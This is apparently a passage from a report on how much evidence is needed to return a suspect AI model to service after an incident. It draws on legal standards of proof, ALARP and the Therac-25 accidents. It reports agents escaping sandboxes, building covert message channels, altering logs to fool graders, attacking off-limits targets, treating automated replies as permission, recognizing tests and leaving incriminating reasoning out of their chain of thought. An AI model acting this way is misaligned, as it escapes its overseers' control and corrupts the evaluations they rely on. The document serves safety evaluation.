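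| Standard | How probable soundness must be | Ratio L/B that the standard suits | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Over 50% | 1 | None |
| Clear and convincing evidence | About 75–80% | 3–4 | None |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Over 95% | 19 | 4.75 |
| Decision rule, worked example | Over 99.99% | 10,000 | 2,500 |

The sibling meets the two lower standards before anyone has tested it, because investigators already consider it 80 percent likely to be sound. Fairly weak evidence would take it past the criminal standard, the law's most demanding. But if it were 95 percent likely to be sound, returning it to service would bring an expected benefit of 0.95B and an expected loss of 500B. The criminal standard is far too lenient here because it suits cases where one error is about 19 times as harmful as the opposite error, and a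 takeover could be far worse than that.

Requiring 99.99 percent confidence for every use would be equally wrong. A standard that suits a general release with tools would keep a sound model out of an isolated research environment, where a mistake might do very little harm. Legal scholars have argued about whether murder should require stronger proof than petty theft, since the consequences of a wrong verdict differ. For AI models, the stakes can differ by several orders of magnitude between two uses of the same weights, which makes a single standard much harder to defend.

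The criminal standard also suits a different kind of question from the one a suspect model raises. In *Addington*, Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely, and his lawyers wanted the court to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court required less than that, but more than the balance of probabilities. Burger reasoned that the criminal standard works because it applies to "specific, knowable facts", such as whether the accused committed the act, whereas a finding that someone is mentally ill and dangerous depends on expert interpretation and may never be provable to that standard. He added that doctors and family would have continuing opportunities to correct a wrongful commitment. A model's disposition is more like dangerousness than like a past act, so its absence is similarly hard to prove. Wrongly keeping a sound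 model out of service is also easier to correct than wrongly returning a dangerous one, because the developer can switch the sound model back on next month but may not be able to undo a takeover.

Even under a fixed standard of proof, the amount of evidence needed depends on how probable the claim was to begin with. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001), a deportation case in the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann said that the civil standard always means more likely than not, but that it takes more cogent evidence to persuade somebody that an animal seen in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian. A developer should likewise want more evidence about a close sibling of the suspect model than about a distant one, even if it intends to use them for the same job, because the close sibling is more likely to share any fault.

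The level of certainty required to return a model to service does not fix the ratio of unsound models returned to sound models kept out. Many people read Blackstone's maxim that ten guilty people should escape before one innocent suffers as requiring 91 percent certainty of guilt. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that this threshold need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. Similarly, requiring 99.99 percent certainty that a model is sound means that at most about one return in 10,000 should be a mistake, provided the probabilities are accurate. It doesn't determine how many sound models stay out of service, which could be nearly all of them if the available tests are poor.

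### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, traces the idea to a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to prevent five bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

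HSE has no formula for "gross", but under its rules of thumb for nuclear risks, costs can reach twice the benefits where the risk to the public is low and ten times where it is high. If the evidence about the sibling is only just sufficient, the expected loss roughly equals B, and a monitor that cuts L by a tenth saves about 0.1B. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify installing it at any price below that. Under ALARP, the developer would have to install it at prices up to 0.2B with the lower factor, or up to B with the higher one.

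ALARP therefore complements the decision rule by determining which safeguards a developer must add. Those safeguards lower L, which reduces the evidence needed for a return. But a developer could install every reasonable safeguard and still be left with an unacceptable risk. HSE has separate guidance on the related question of whether a risk is tolerable.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

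Nobody can measure L for a takeover attempt, and a prior of 20 percent is a judgment. Medicine has the same problem despite having much better data. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to determine the therapeutic threshold, which depends partly on how each clinician or patient subjectively weighs the risks. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe warned in 1971 that formulas and decimal points could persuade jurors that their role was largely mechanical. A developer could also use a formula to justify the answer it wants, by choosing a value of L that yields it.

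The best reply is that a developer who returns a model has already made these judgments, whether or not it writes them down. Suppose it returns the sibling on evidence that it thinks cuts the odds of the disposition by a factor of 20, to 1 to 80. The decision then makes sense only if a wrong return is less than 80 times as bad as a right one is good. Outsiders can dispute that claim if the developer states it explicitly.

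Trying a range of inputs also helps, and HSE expects it of employers who use cost-benefit analysis to argue that further safety measures aren't worth their cost. With priors from 5 to 50 percent and L between 1,000 and 100,000 times B, the likelihood ratio needed runs from about 53 to 100,000. That range is too wide to treat 2,500 as a pass mark, but evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 is too weak anywhere in it. The calculation is good enough to reject weak evidence for high-stakes uses and to show which disagreements matter, but not to settle a close case.

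### The objection that a very large loss forbids any return

If L includes the permanent loss of human control, one could argue that it is a billion times B, or infinite. If it is a billion times B, the sibling would need evidence strong enough to shift the odds by a factor of 250 million. If L is infinite, only certainty would be enough.

If L is infinite, the same argument would rule out every release, because no developer can be certain about a new model either. Some people would accept that conclusion, but it has nothing to do with the incident. If L is finite but enormous, the decision depends on what happens if the suspect model stays off. Suppose the suspect model has a 2 percent chance of having the disposition, and the model that would replace it has a 1 percent chance. Returning the suspect model then adds one percentage point of risk, not two. A developer could abuse this comparison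 to justify returning any model by pointing to another that is nearly as doubtful. The developer may also be able to switch both models off.

Restricting how the model is used is a better answer, because L depends on the use. The loss that rules out a general release with tools may be impossible, or nearly so, when a few researchers study the model on an isolated machine. So a very large L usually rules out some uses of a model but not others.

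The objection is correct for the most dangerous uses, but the rule ought to have the effect it describes. Kaur found that when harm is rare enough, no test set of feasible size can supply the evidence, and argued that other kinds of evidence must then supply it. If they can't, the developer should keep the model out of those uses, even though the model may well be sound and its users will lose B.

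## Why failing to reproduce the behavior does not clear a model

After an incident, the natural first test is to put the suspect model back in the same situation and see whether it repeats the behavior. If it behaves well every time, that is usually much weaker evidence that the model is fine than people tend to think.

A sound model always passes this test, at least for the behavior in question, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 1 divided by the chance that a model with the disposition would also pass. That chance can easily exceed the 1 in 2,500 that the worked example allowed for the sibling model, because the behavior may be rare, the model may recognize the test, or the test may omit something the behavior depends on.

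### Rare behavior

Suppose the behavior appears in a fraction q of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all come up clean is

(1 − q)^n

If a faulty model shows the behavior in 1 of every 10,000 runs, it will get through a thousand runs without showing it about 90 percent of the time. A sound model would always do so, which makes the likelihood ratio only about 1.1. Failing to reproduce the behavior in a thousand runs is therefore very weak evidence that the model is sound.

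By the statistical rule of three, n clean runs rule out, at 95 percent confidence, any rate above about 3/n. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs.

A test result with "95 percent confidence" is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs has about a 5 percent chance of passing 30,000 runs, so a pass gives a likelihood ratio of only about 20 in favor of the model being clean. Reaching the ratio of 2,500 that the sibling needs would take about 78,000 clean runs, assuming the same rate of misbehavior. A model that misbehaves half as often has a 22 percent chance of passing 30,000 runs, and would still show the behavior about five times a day in a service with 100,000 daily uses. Testers seldom know the rate in advance, so they seldom know how many runs would be enough.

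### Recognized tests

With enough money and time, more runs can solve the problem of rarity. They do much less about evaluation awareness. Let r be the chance that a model with the disposition recognizes the whole test suite for what it is and behaves throughout. Its chance of a clean result is then

r + (1 − r)(1 − q)^n

More runs shrink the second term toward zero but don't change the first, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/r. If r is 20 percent, the cap is 5. The table gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result, assuming the model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs when it doesn't recognize the suite.

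| Clean runs | r = 0 | r = 5% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 30,000 | 20 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 80,000 | About 3,000 | 19.9 | 5.0 |
| 200,000 | About 490 million | 20 | 5.0 |

A ratio of 5 lowers the probability that the sibling has the disposition from 20 percent to just under 5 percent. For a clean result to give a ratio of 2,500, r would have to be below 0.04 percent, so testers would have to be almost certain that no model with the disposition could recognize their suite as a test.

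The cap applies because a model can recognize the whole suite as a test. The runs in a suite usually share a harness, a style of instruction and a simulated setting, so a model that recognizes one run as a test will probably recognize many of the others. If the model instead had a separate 20 percent chance of recognizing each run, the testers would lose only about a fifth of their runs and could make up for it by doing 25 percent more.

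A second suite, built differently by different people, may therefore be worth more than another million runs of the first. Five suites that each had an independent 20 percent chance of being recognized would raise the cap to 3,125. Independence is doubtful, though, because whatever helps a model recognize one simulated company probably helps it recognize the next. Software engineers have tried something similar by having separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could not justify the assumption of independent failures at the very high levels of reliability where it matters.

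The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives mixed evidence about r. The agents were looking for solutions to their evaluation tasks, so they apparently knew they were being evaluated and broke in anyway. For that behavior, r may be fairly low. But OpenAI also found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs so that the automated grader would not notice they had cheated. The models described these attempts openly in their reasoning text, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. None of the attempts it observed to alter the record of tool use changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, but if one had, testers might have counted a bad run as clean. A model disposed to seize control would also have a much stronger reason to hide that disposition than a model cheating on a benchmark has to hide its cheating.

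### Missing conditions

If the behavior depends on something the test leaves out, the model will pass every run whether or not it has the disposition. The likelihood ratio of those passing results is then exactly 1, however many times the testers run it. For example, a model that misbehaves only when it reads a secret phrase will pass any test that doesn't contain the phrase.

The conditions behind the July incident were less exotic but would still have been easy to miss. OpenAI attributed the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

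Suppose testers rerun the suspect model on a version of ExploitGym without the tasks that nobody has solved. Removing those tasks would be reasonable for other purposes, since a broken task measures nothing. But if misbehavior followed the same pattern as the discussions, its rate would fall to about an eleventh, and the testers would need about 11 times as many runs to find it.

A test can also fail to reproduce the behavior because its runs are too short. OpenAI allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products allow, and participation in the message board could rise with the amount of reasoning. In the GitHub case, OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, so a test with a 30-minute limit would have ended before the escape.

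The agents' history is probably the hardest condition to recreate. On May 8, an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that required files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, the software package service, but left a file there. On May 12, another agent needed a missing protein database file, reasoned that some other agent might have it, and left a note asking for it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and the information they exchanged later helped them reach the internet.

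A fresh copy of the same model, alone in a new sandbox, would find no notes from other agents. But the message board was partly a product of training, since OpenAI found that agents had occasionally learned to improvise communication channels there, even with the official collaboration tool switched off. The model was inclined to use such a channel, but a test with a single agent would give it little opportunity to do so.

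A behavior that requires several conditions at once can be much rarer in tests than any one of those conditions. If it requires four, and each occurs independently in one test run out of ten, all four occur together in one run out of 10,000. They may coincide more often in service, because hard tasks tend to run long and long runs give an agent time to explore its environment. Tests can therefore understate how often the behavior occurs in service, even if every condition appears in some test runs.

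### The Therac-25

In the 1980s, engineers repeatedly failed to reproduce faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), and hospitals went on using it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits and regulators' files. The Therac-25 treated tumors with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, and a turntable had to put the right equipment in the beam's path for each mode. The earlier Therac-20 had independent hardware to block a dangerous beam, but AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25. Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

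The first accident was in Marietta, Georgia. According to *Fatal Dose*, another account of the accidents, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, stayed late trying to reproduce a beam strong enough to have caused the injury. Whenever he changed any part of the prescribed treatment, the safety system shut off the beam. AECL's engineers told him that the failure he suspected wasn't possible.

Seven weeks later, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. The same machine treated six other patients later that day without incident. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction, but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It changed the design and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, although it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not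 be sure of the cause. Hospitals returned to normal operation.

In December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a strange striped burn after treatment on a machine with the new switch design. AECL replied that no malfunction could have caused it. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, because of the added safety devices and the improvement AECL claimed for them, the staff had not believed there was an overdose. The repair had been based on a guess, and it made the staff less willing to believe the next warning.

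The accidents that exposed the fault happened at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas. On March 21, 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor back, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below what she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did after the machine's frequent harmless stops. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180.

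AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and never saw Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the calibration satisfactory. The center put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received an overdose. He died on May 1, and the first patient died five months after his accident.

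This time Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the accident with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort, they got Malfunction 54 to appear. The error depended on typing speed. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished changing the mode within that time, part of the software kept the old settings. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to trigger the error at will. When an AECL engineer called the next day to say he couldn't reproduce it, Hager told him to type faster, and AECL then got a similar malfunction on its own machine.

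The tests in March used the right machine and software, but apparently nobody edited a prescription as fast as the operator had. The center had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident, but by the rule of three, that record excludes only accident rates above about 1 in 170 patients. The record was also misleading because the operator had become faster with practice, so her early treatments were less likely to trigger the fault than her later ones.

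The Therac-20 shared some of its software with the Therac-25. As Leveson and Turner recount, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, at first failed to reproduce the error on his Therac-20. Two months later he linked it to the fuses and breakers that had tripped for years whenever a new class of students began using the machine and editing its settings in unusual ways. The Therac-20 had the same bug, but its hardware prevented the beam from turning on. In the terms used for AI models, it was a sibling that had the fault but was safe to use because it was restricted.

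In January 1987, a second patient at Yakima received an overdose, and again investigators could not reproduce the fault. AECL found it by examining the software. On every 256th pass through a setup routine, a counter rolled over to zero and the program skipped its check of the turntable. The operator had pressed a button just as the counter reached zero. If each press had a 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with the rollover, an investigator would have needed about 765 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault.

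This bug was different from the one at Tyler, so fixing the Tyler bug alone would not have prevented this accident. AECL's quality assurance manager said the full set of changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it, but AECL had not yet installed them. In February the FDA declared the machine defective and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment. FDA staff accepted in an internal memo that the planned changes would probably fix the known faults, but expressed no such confidence about unknown ones. The eventual changes included hardware interlocks that could stop a dangerous beam even if the software failed.

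### How much testing can prove

Other software engineers worked out how far a clean record can go. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for a time T without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

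T/(T + t)

If the only evidence about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but the total number of hours needed stays the same. By the same reasoning, a model that has completed 30,000 test runs without showing the behavior has a 23 percent chance of getting through its first 100,000 uses without showing it.

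That figure is too pessimistic for a suspect model in one respect, because the calculation gives no weight to the possibility that the failure rate is exactly zero. A sound model would have a rate of zero for the behavior being tested. Someone with good reason to think the model sound should therefore be more confident, but the added confidence comes mainly from that reason rather than from the tests. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe in the million before testing starts.

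Butler and Finelli also found, using classical statistics, that standard methods of estimating reliability require an impractical amount of testing for software that lives depend on. Projecting future reliability from the faults found and fixed so far didn't remove the problem.

One reason is that testing tends to find frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure reached about 289 units after engineers had tested it for 22 times that long. The estimate reached about 1,054 units after they had tested for 70 times that long. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce new faults, so a program needs a long clean run after each fix before anyone can be confident in it. Retraining a suspect model raises the same difficulty,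 because the earlier clean runs came from different weights.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, strongly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but also recognizes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

None of this sets a fixed numerical limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that people had credited them with setting one, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They also observed that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to whether the test setup was trustworthy and whether the results were judged correctly. AI developers may face a similar problem. They can often run a great many tests, but then have to ask whether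 the model recognized the simulation and whether the grader missed anything.

### When a clean result counts

A clean rerun can be strong evidence if the testers know how to trigger the behavior. Suppose investigators recreate the incident well enough that the incident model misbehaves in 20 percent of runs, then test the sibling in the same setup. If the sibling had an equally strong disposition, it would pass 36 runs in a row only about once in 3,100 attempts. Those 36 clean runs give a likelihood ratio above 2,500, a level that took about 78,000 runs to reach when the rate was 1 in 10,000.

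The incident model is the positive control here. Its misbehavior also offers some reassurance about evaluation awareness, since the test setup evidently didn't suppress the behavior in that model. The sibling might still be better at recognizing tests, in which case the 1/r cap applies as before. It might also have a weaker disposition to misbehave, or one triggered by other conditions. Hager's fast typing was a good way to check whether a repair had removed the Tyler bug, but it would not have uncovered the counter bug at Yakima.

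Clean results can also be enough when the stakes are low. If wrongly returning a model is only 10 times as bad as rightly returning one is good, returning the sibling requires a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which is possible even when r is 20 percent. Clean results might then justify returning it for research on an isolated machine.

A successful reproduction is much stronger evidence than a failed one because a sound model would hardly ever seem to show the behavior. Suppose there is a 20 percent probability that a suspect model has the disposition. A round of testing has a 10 percent chance of bringing out the behavior if the model has the disposition, and a 0.1 percent chance of seeming to bring it out if the model is sound, perhaps through a grading mistake. If the testers don't see the behavior, the probability that the model has the disposition falls to about 18 percent. If they do see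 it, the probability rises to about 96 percent.

Reproductions can also mislead, because the testers may have given instructions that practically asked for the behavior or removed safeguards that every customer would have. In either case, the disposition may matter for some levels of service and not for others. But testers who can produce a behavior can vary the setup to find out what it depends on. Once Hager could trigger Malfunction 54 at will, he could measure the radiation it delivered and explain to AECL how to trigger it. Two days after the second accident, AECL had measured a dose of 25,000 rads on its own machine.

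## What behavioral tests can show

Testers can't learn much from a suspect model's clean result until they can trigger the behavior as reliably as Hager eventually triggered Malfunction 54.

### A test program for a suspect model

The first step is to rebuild the incident's conditions from the logs, in an isolated environment, with the same kind of task, harness, instructions, tools and time limit. OpenAI did something like this after the July break-in. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes taking the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planting a second copy of the solution in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Security engineers call such a target a honeypot. A model that keeps failing at its assigned task can leave the honeypot alone or cheat by breaking into it.

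Testers should then vary the conditions one at a time, because they can seldom tell from the logs which one mattered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had an incident in 2026 while running one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet. OpenAI reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access, and that AISI considered this a possible cause.

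Testers can check whether the instructions affected a model's behavior by changing them. In a later simulation, AISI found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits. When AISI made the restriction more explicit, the count fell to 2 of 500. A tester who had clarified the restriction while rebuilding the test would have needed about 30 times as many runs to see the same number of attacks.

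The testers then run the incident model in the rebuilt environment as a positive control. If it behaves well, the environment is probably missing something. In OpenAI's honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played the smaller part in the break-in, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypots in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI had switched off Sol's cybersecurity safeguards, so customers would not see this rate, but the result shows that the test can bring out the behavior.

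It also helps to run the same tests on a model that nobody suspects. This shows how often the graders flag innocent behavior and how much bad behavior is normal. The Decoder reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. Sol cheated in 12.6 percent, between GPT-5.5 at 11.4 percent and GPT-5.4 at 14.1 percent. A general test of cheating would not have singled out Sol as the model that later helped break into another company.

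The testers run the suspect model only after that, under the same conditions and preferably with graders who don't know which model they are grading. Astra counts as a suspect here because a model from its family had taken over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure on July 19. Astra did not attack the honeypots.

The strength of that zero as evidence depends on how weak a disposition would still matter. Ten clean runs would give a likelihood ratio above 2,500 against Astra having a disposition to attack as often as Sol. Reaching the same ratio would take 138 clean runs for a disposition a tenth as strong, and about 1,400 for one a hundredth as strong. With a good positive control, a few runs can rule out a strong disposition, but ruling out a weak one can still take many. OpenAI cautions that the result provides limited evidence about other tasks, since the test involved only two planted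 services and unusually hard problems.

### When the incident model is locked away

Locking away IM1, the main model in the July break-in, was sensible containment, but testers now can't run it as a positive control. A clean result from a suspect relative of IM1 could therefore mean either that the relative is sound or that the rebuilt test lacks something the behavior needs. If the testers put the chance that something is missing at 30 percent, the likelihood ratio in favor of the relative being sound can't exceed about 3.3, however many runs they do. (The reasoning is the same as for the 1/r cap on tests that a model may recognize.) They also can't measure how often IM1 shows the behavior, which they would have used to decide how many times to run the relative.

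There are substitutes, but none is as good. Researchers could test Sol, which took part in the same incident, but a test that provokes Sol may miss whatever came from IM1's training in persistence and collaboration. They could deliberately train a model to misbehave, though an artificial fault may be easier to trigger than the real one. They could also give the suspect model the first half of a rollout from the incident and see how it continues. This puts the model at the critical moment, but it has to continue reasoning that it might never have produced.

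A better compromise is to keep the weights encrypted and let a few researchers run the model on machines with no route to any network. That seems a reasonable risk after the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not be after a takeover attempt, since the researchers would be running the model everyone was trying to contain. If the developer decides never to run it again, its siblings will be harder to clear while that decision stands, and restricting them becomes the more realistic basis for returning them to service.

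### Astra and Sol on AISI's test

In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models on one test. The models faced difficult cybersecurity tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. AISI based the design on real incidents in which models had attacked open-source software projects. The test was entirely simulated, with other language models generating all the network's responses. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

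*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply chain attack (an attack on software that others would go on to install) in 29.2 percent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Even with only 100 runs per model, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Sol. The absolute rates are less certain. OpenAI's system card gives 60 out of 499, or 12 percent, and the difference could come from the version of the test, the checkpoint, or what counted as an attack.

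The honeypot test had ranked the two models the opposite way. Sol attacked in more than half of its runs on that test and Astra never did, although both tests involved hard cybersecurity tasks and a tempting, off-limits target. A developer who had run only the honeypot test could have concluded that Astra lacked the disposition. AISI's result suggests that Astra had a version of it that appeared under somewhat different conditions, at least in a simulation. This is a strong argument for varying the rebuilt incident widely and letting outsiders design some of the variations.

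Part of the gap on AISI's test may reflect skill more than inclination, because a model has to be capable of an attack to complete one. In a separate exercise, AISI told models to break into a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Testers should count attempts as well as successes, because a sibling that tries and fails still has the disposition to attack, and a more capable successor might succeed.

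The models also differed in how they attacked, which the rates don't show. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A safeguard that makes a model wait for a person to answer its requests for permission might therefore prevent many of Astra's attacks but few of Sol's.

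### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A test that counts only failures gives the same result for two models that each get through a thousand prompts without misbehaving, even if one came close several times and the other never did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to use those near misses.

One forecasting method starts with the chance that a given prompt produces the behavior, called its elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by running the same prompt many times, or sometimes from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. Most prompts have a very low elicitation probability. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few prompts where it is highest, so the method forecasts how high the top values will go as the number of prompts grows.

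Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law, so it shrinks by about the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Another tenfold increase in n should bring it to 2.25, and a further one to about 1.69. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the behavior about 2 percent of the time, even though the worst prompt in the test did so only once in a thousand tries. In practice, the researchers fit a line through the ten highest values.

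They tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent were. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72 percent of the time.

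Jones and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its weights elsewhere, using 100,000 different system prompts. Their forecasts of how likely the model was to choose the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. In the case that matters most for a suspect model, where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the forecasts were off by 0.14. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behavior in open-ended situations.

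The forecasts assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in service. If the behavior needs a condition that the test never includes, there may be no near misses to extrapolate from, and the forecast will be falsely reassuring. A model that recognizes tests causes the same problem. Agents are much harder to measure than chatbots, because repeating one prompt hundreds of times is slow when each run takes hours.

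Even so, the method could help with a suspect model that misbehaves rarely but doesn't hide it. Testers could first apply the method to the incident model, using only prompts from before the incident, and check whether it would have predicted misbehavior. If so, a low forecast for the suspect sibling is some evidence that it will rarely misbehave.

### Evaluation awareness

All these tests assume that the model behaves during testing as it would in service. Recent measurements make this assumption harder to defend than it was a year or two ago. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra for OpenAI. In 41.1 percent of samples, Astra's reasoning text included a statement that the model was being evaluated, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the figure for Astra was 50.6 percent.

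Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra was aware of being tested and Apollo had little time for testing. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

These percentages count only the cases in which a model stated its suspicion, so the true rates could be higher. Hiding the signs of a test is also difficult. In April 2026, AISI described placing an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform, with countermeasures meant to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

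Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the 29.2 percent would overstate the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated, then took actions that affected real systems. A model that can wrongly convince itself that it is being tested is therefore also dangerous.

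Testers can discard the runs in which a model says it suspects a test and check whether the result holds in the rest, but this doesn't remove runs in which the model recognizes the test without saying so. Some researchers look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity instead. Testers can also build the tests from real work, so that there are fewer signs of a test to recognize. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each write a new last turn. A language model simulated the tool responses.

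The resulting runs were fairly realistic. When OpenAI had another model pick out the original from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's version 42.6 percent of the time. Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time. Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of these runs, far below Apollo's figures but well above Sol's 2.8 percent and the 0.76 percent in the original conversations.

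OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehavior, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without approval. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol after excluding every task on which either model had voiced awareness. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, which is a little worrying because exposed credentials had helped agents get into Hugging Face.

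Neither model received a flag at the highest level in the 54,218 tasks. OpenAI reserves that level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, which makes it the level closest to a takeover attempt. But a model that would take such an action once in 100,000 tasks would get through all 54,218 without doing so about 58 percent of the time, so the clean record has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7 against a disposition that rare. Ordinary office work also contains few of the conditions that preceded the break-in. Tests built from real usage are good at measuring common faults without alerting the model, but they can't replace a reconstruction of the incident.

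### Reading the reasoning text

Testers can read the reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models write before they act. This may reveal a disposition even in runs where the model didn't act on it. On the honeypot test, 43 percent of a sample of Sol's runs included speculation about whether other agents were around and how to contact them. Fewer than 4 percent of Astra's runs did, and Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2 percent. Testers who saw only the models' actions would have had much less to compare.

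A model's reasoning can also show why it behaved well. OpenAI checks for what it calls oversight gaming, where a model acts on thoughts about its graders or monitors in a way that makes the result less meaningful. A model passes a honeypot test if it leaves the honeypot alone because it has no permission to attack it, but if it does so because it has recognized the honeypot, the result is almost no evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

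However, reading the reasoning works less well on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI found that Astra writes less of it, sometimes almost none, and more often leaves out the incriminating part. Astra can also do more without writing anything down, and has more control over what it writes. CoT-Control, a set of tests by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), measures whether a model follows instructions to reason in some unnatural way, such as without certain keywords. In reasoning of about a thousand tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. When instructed in one prompt to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

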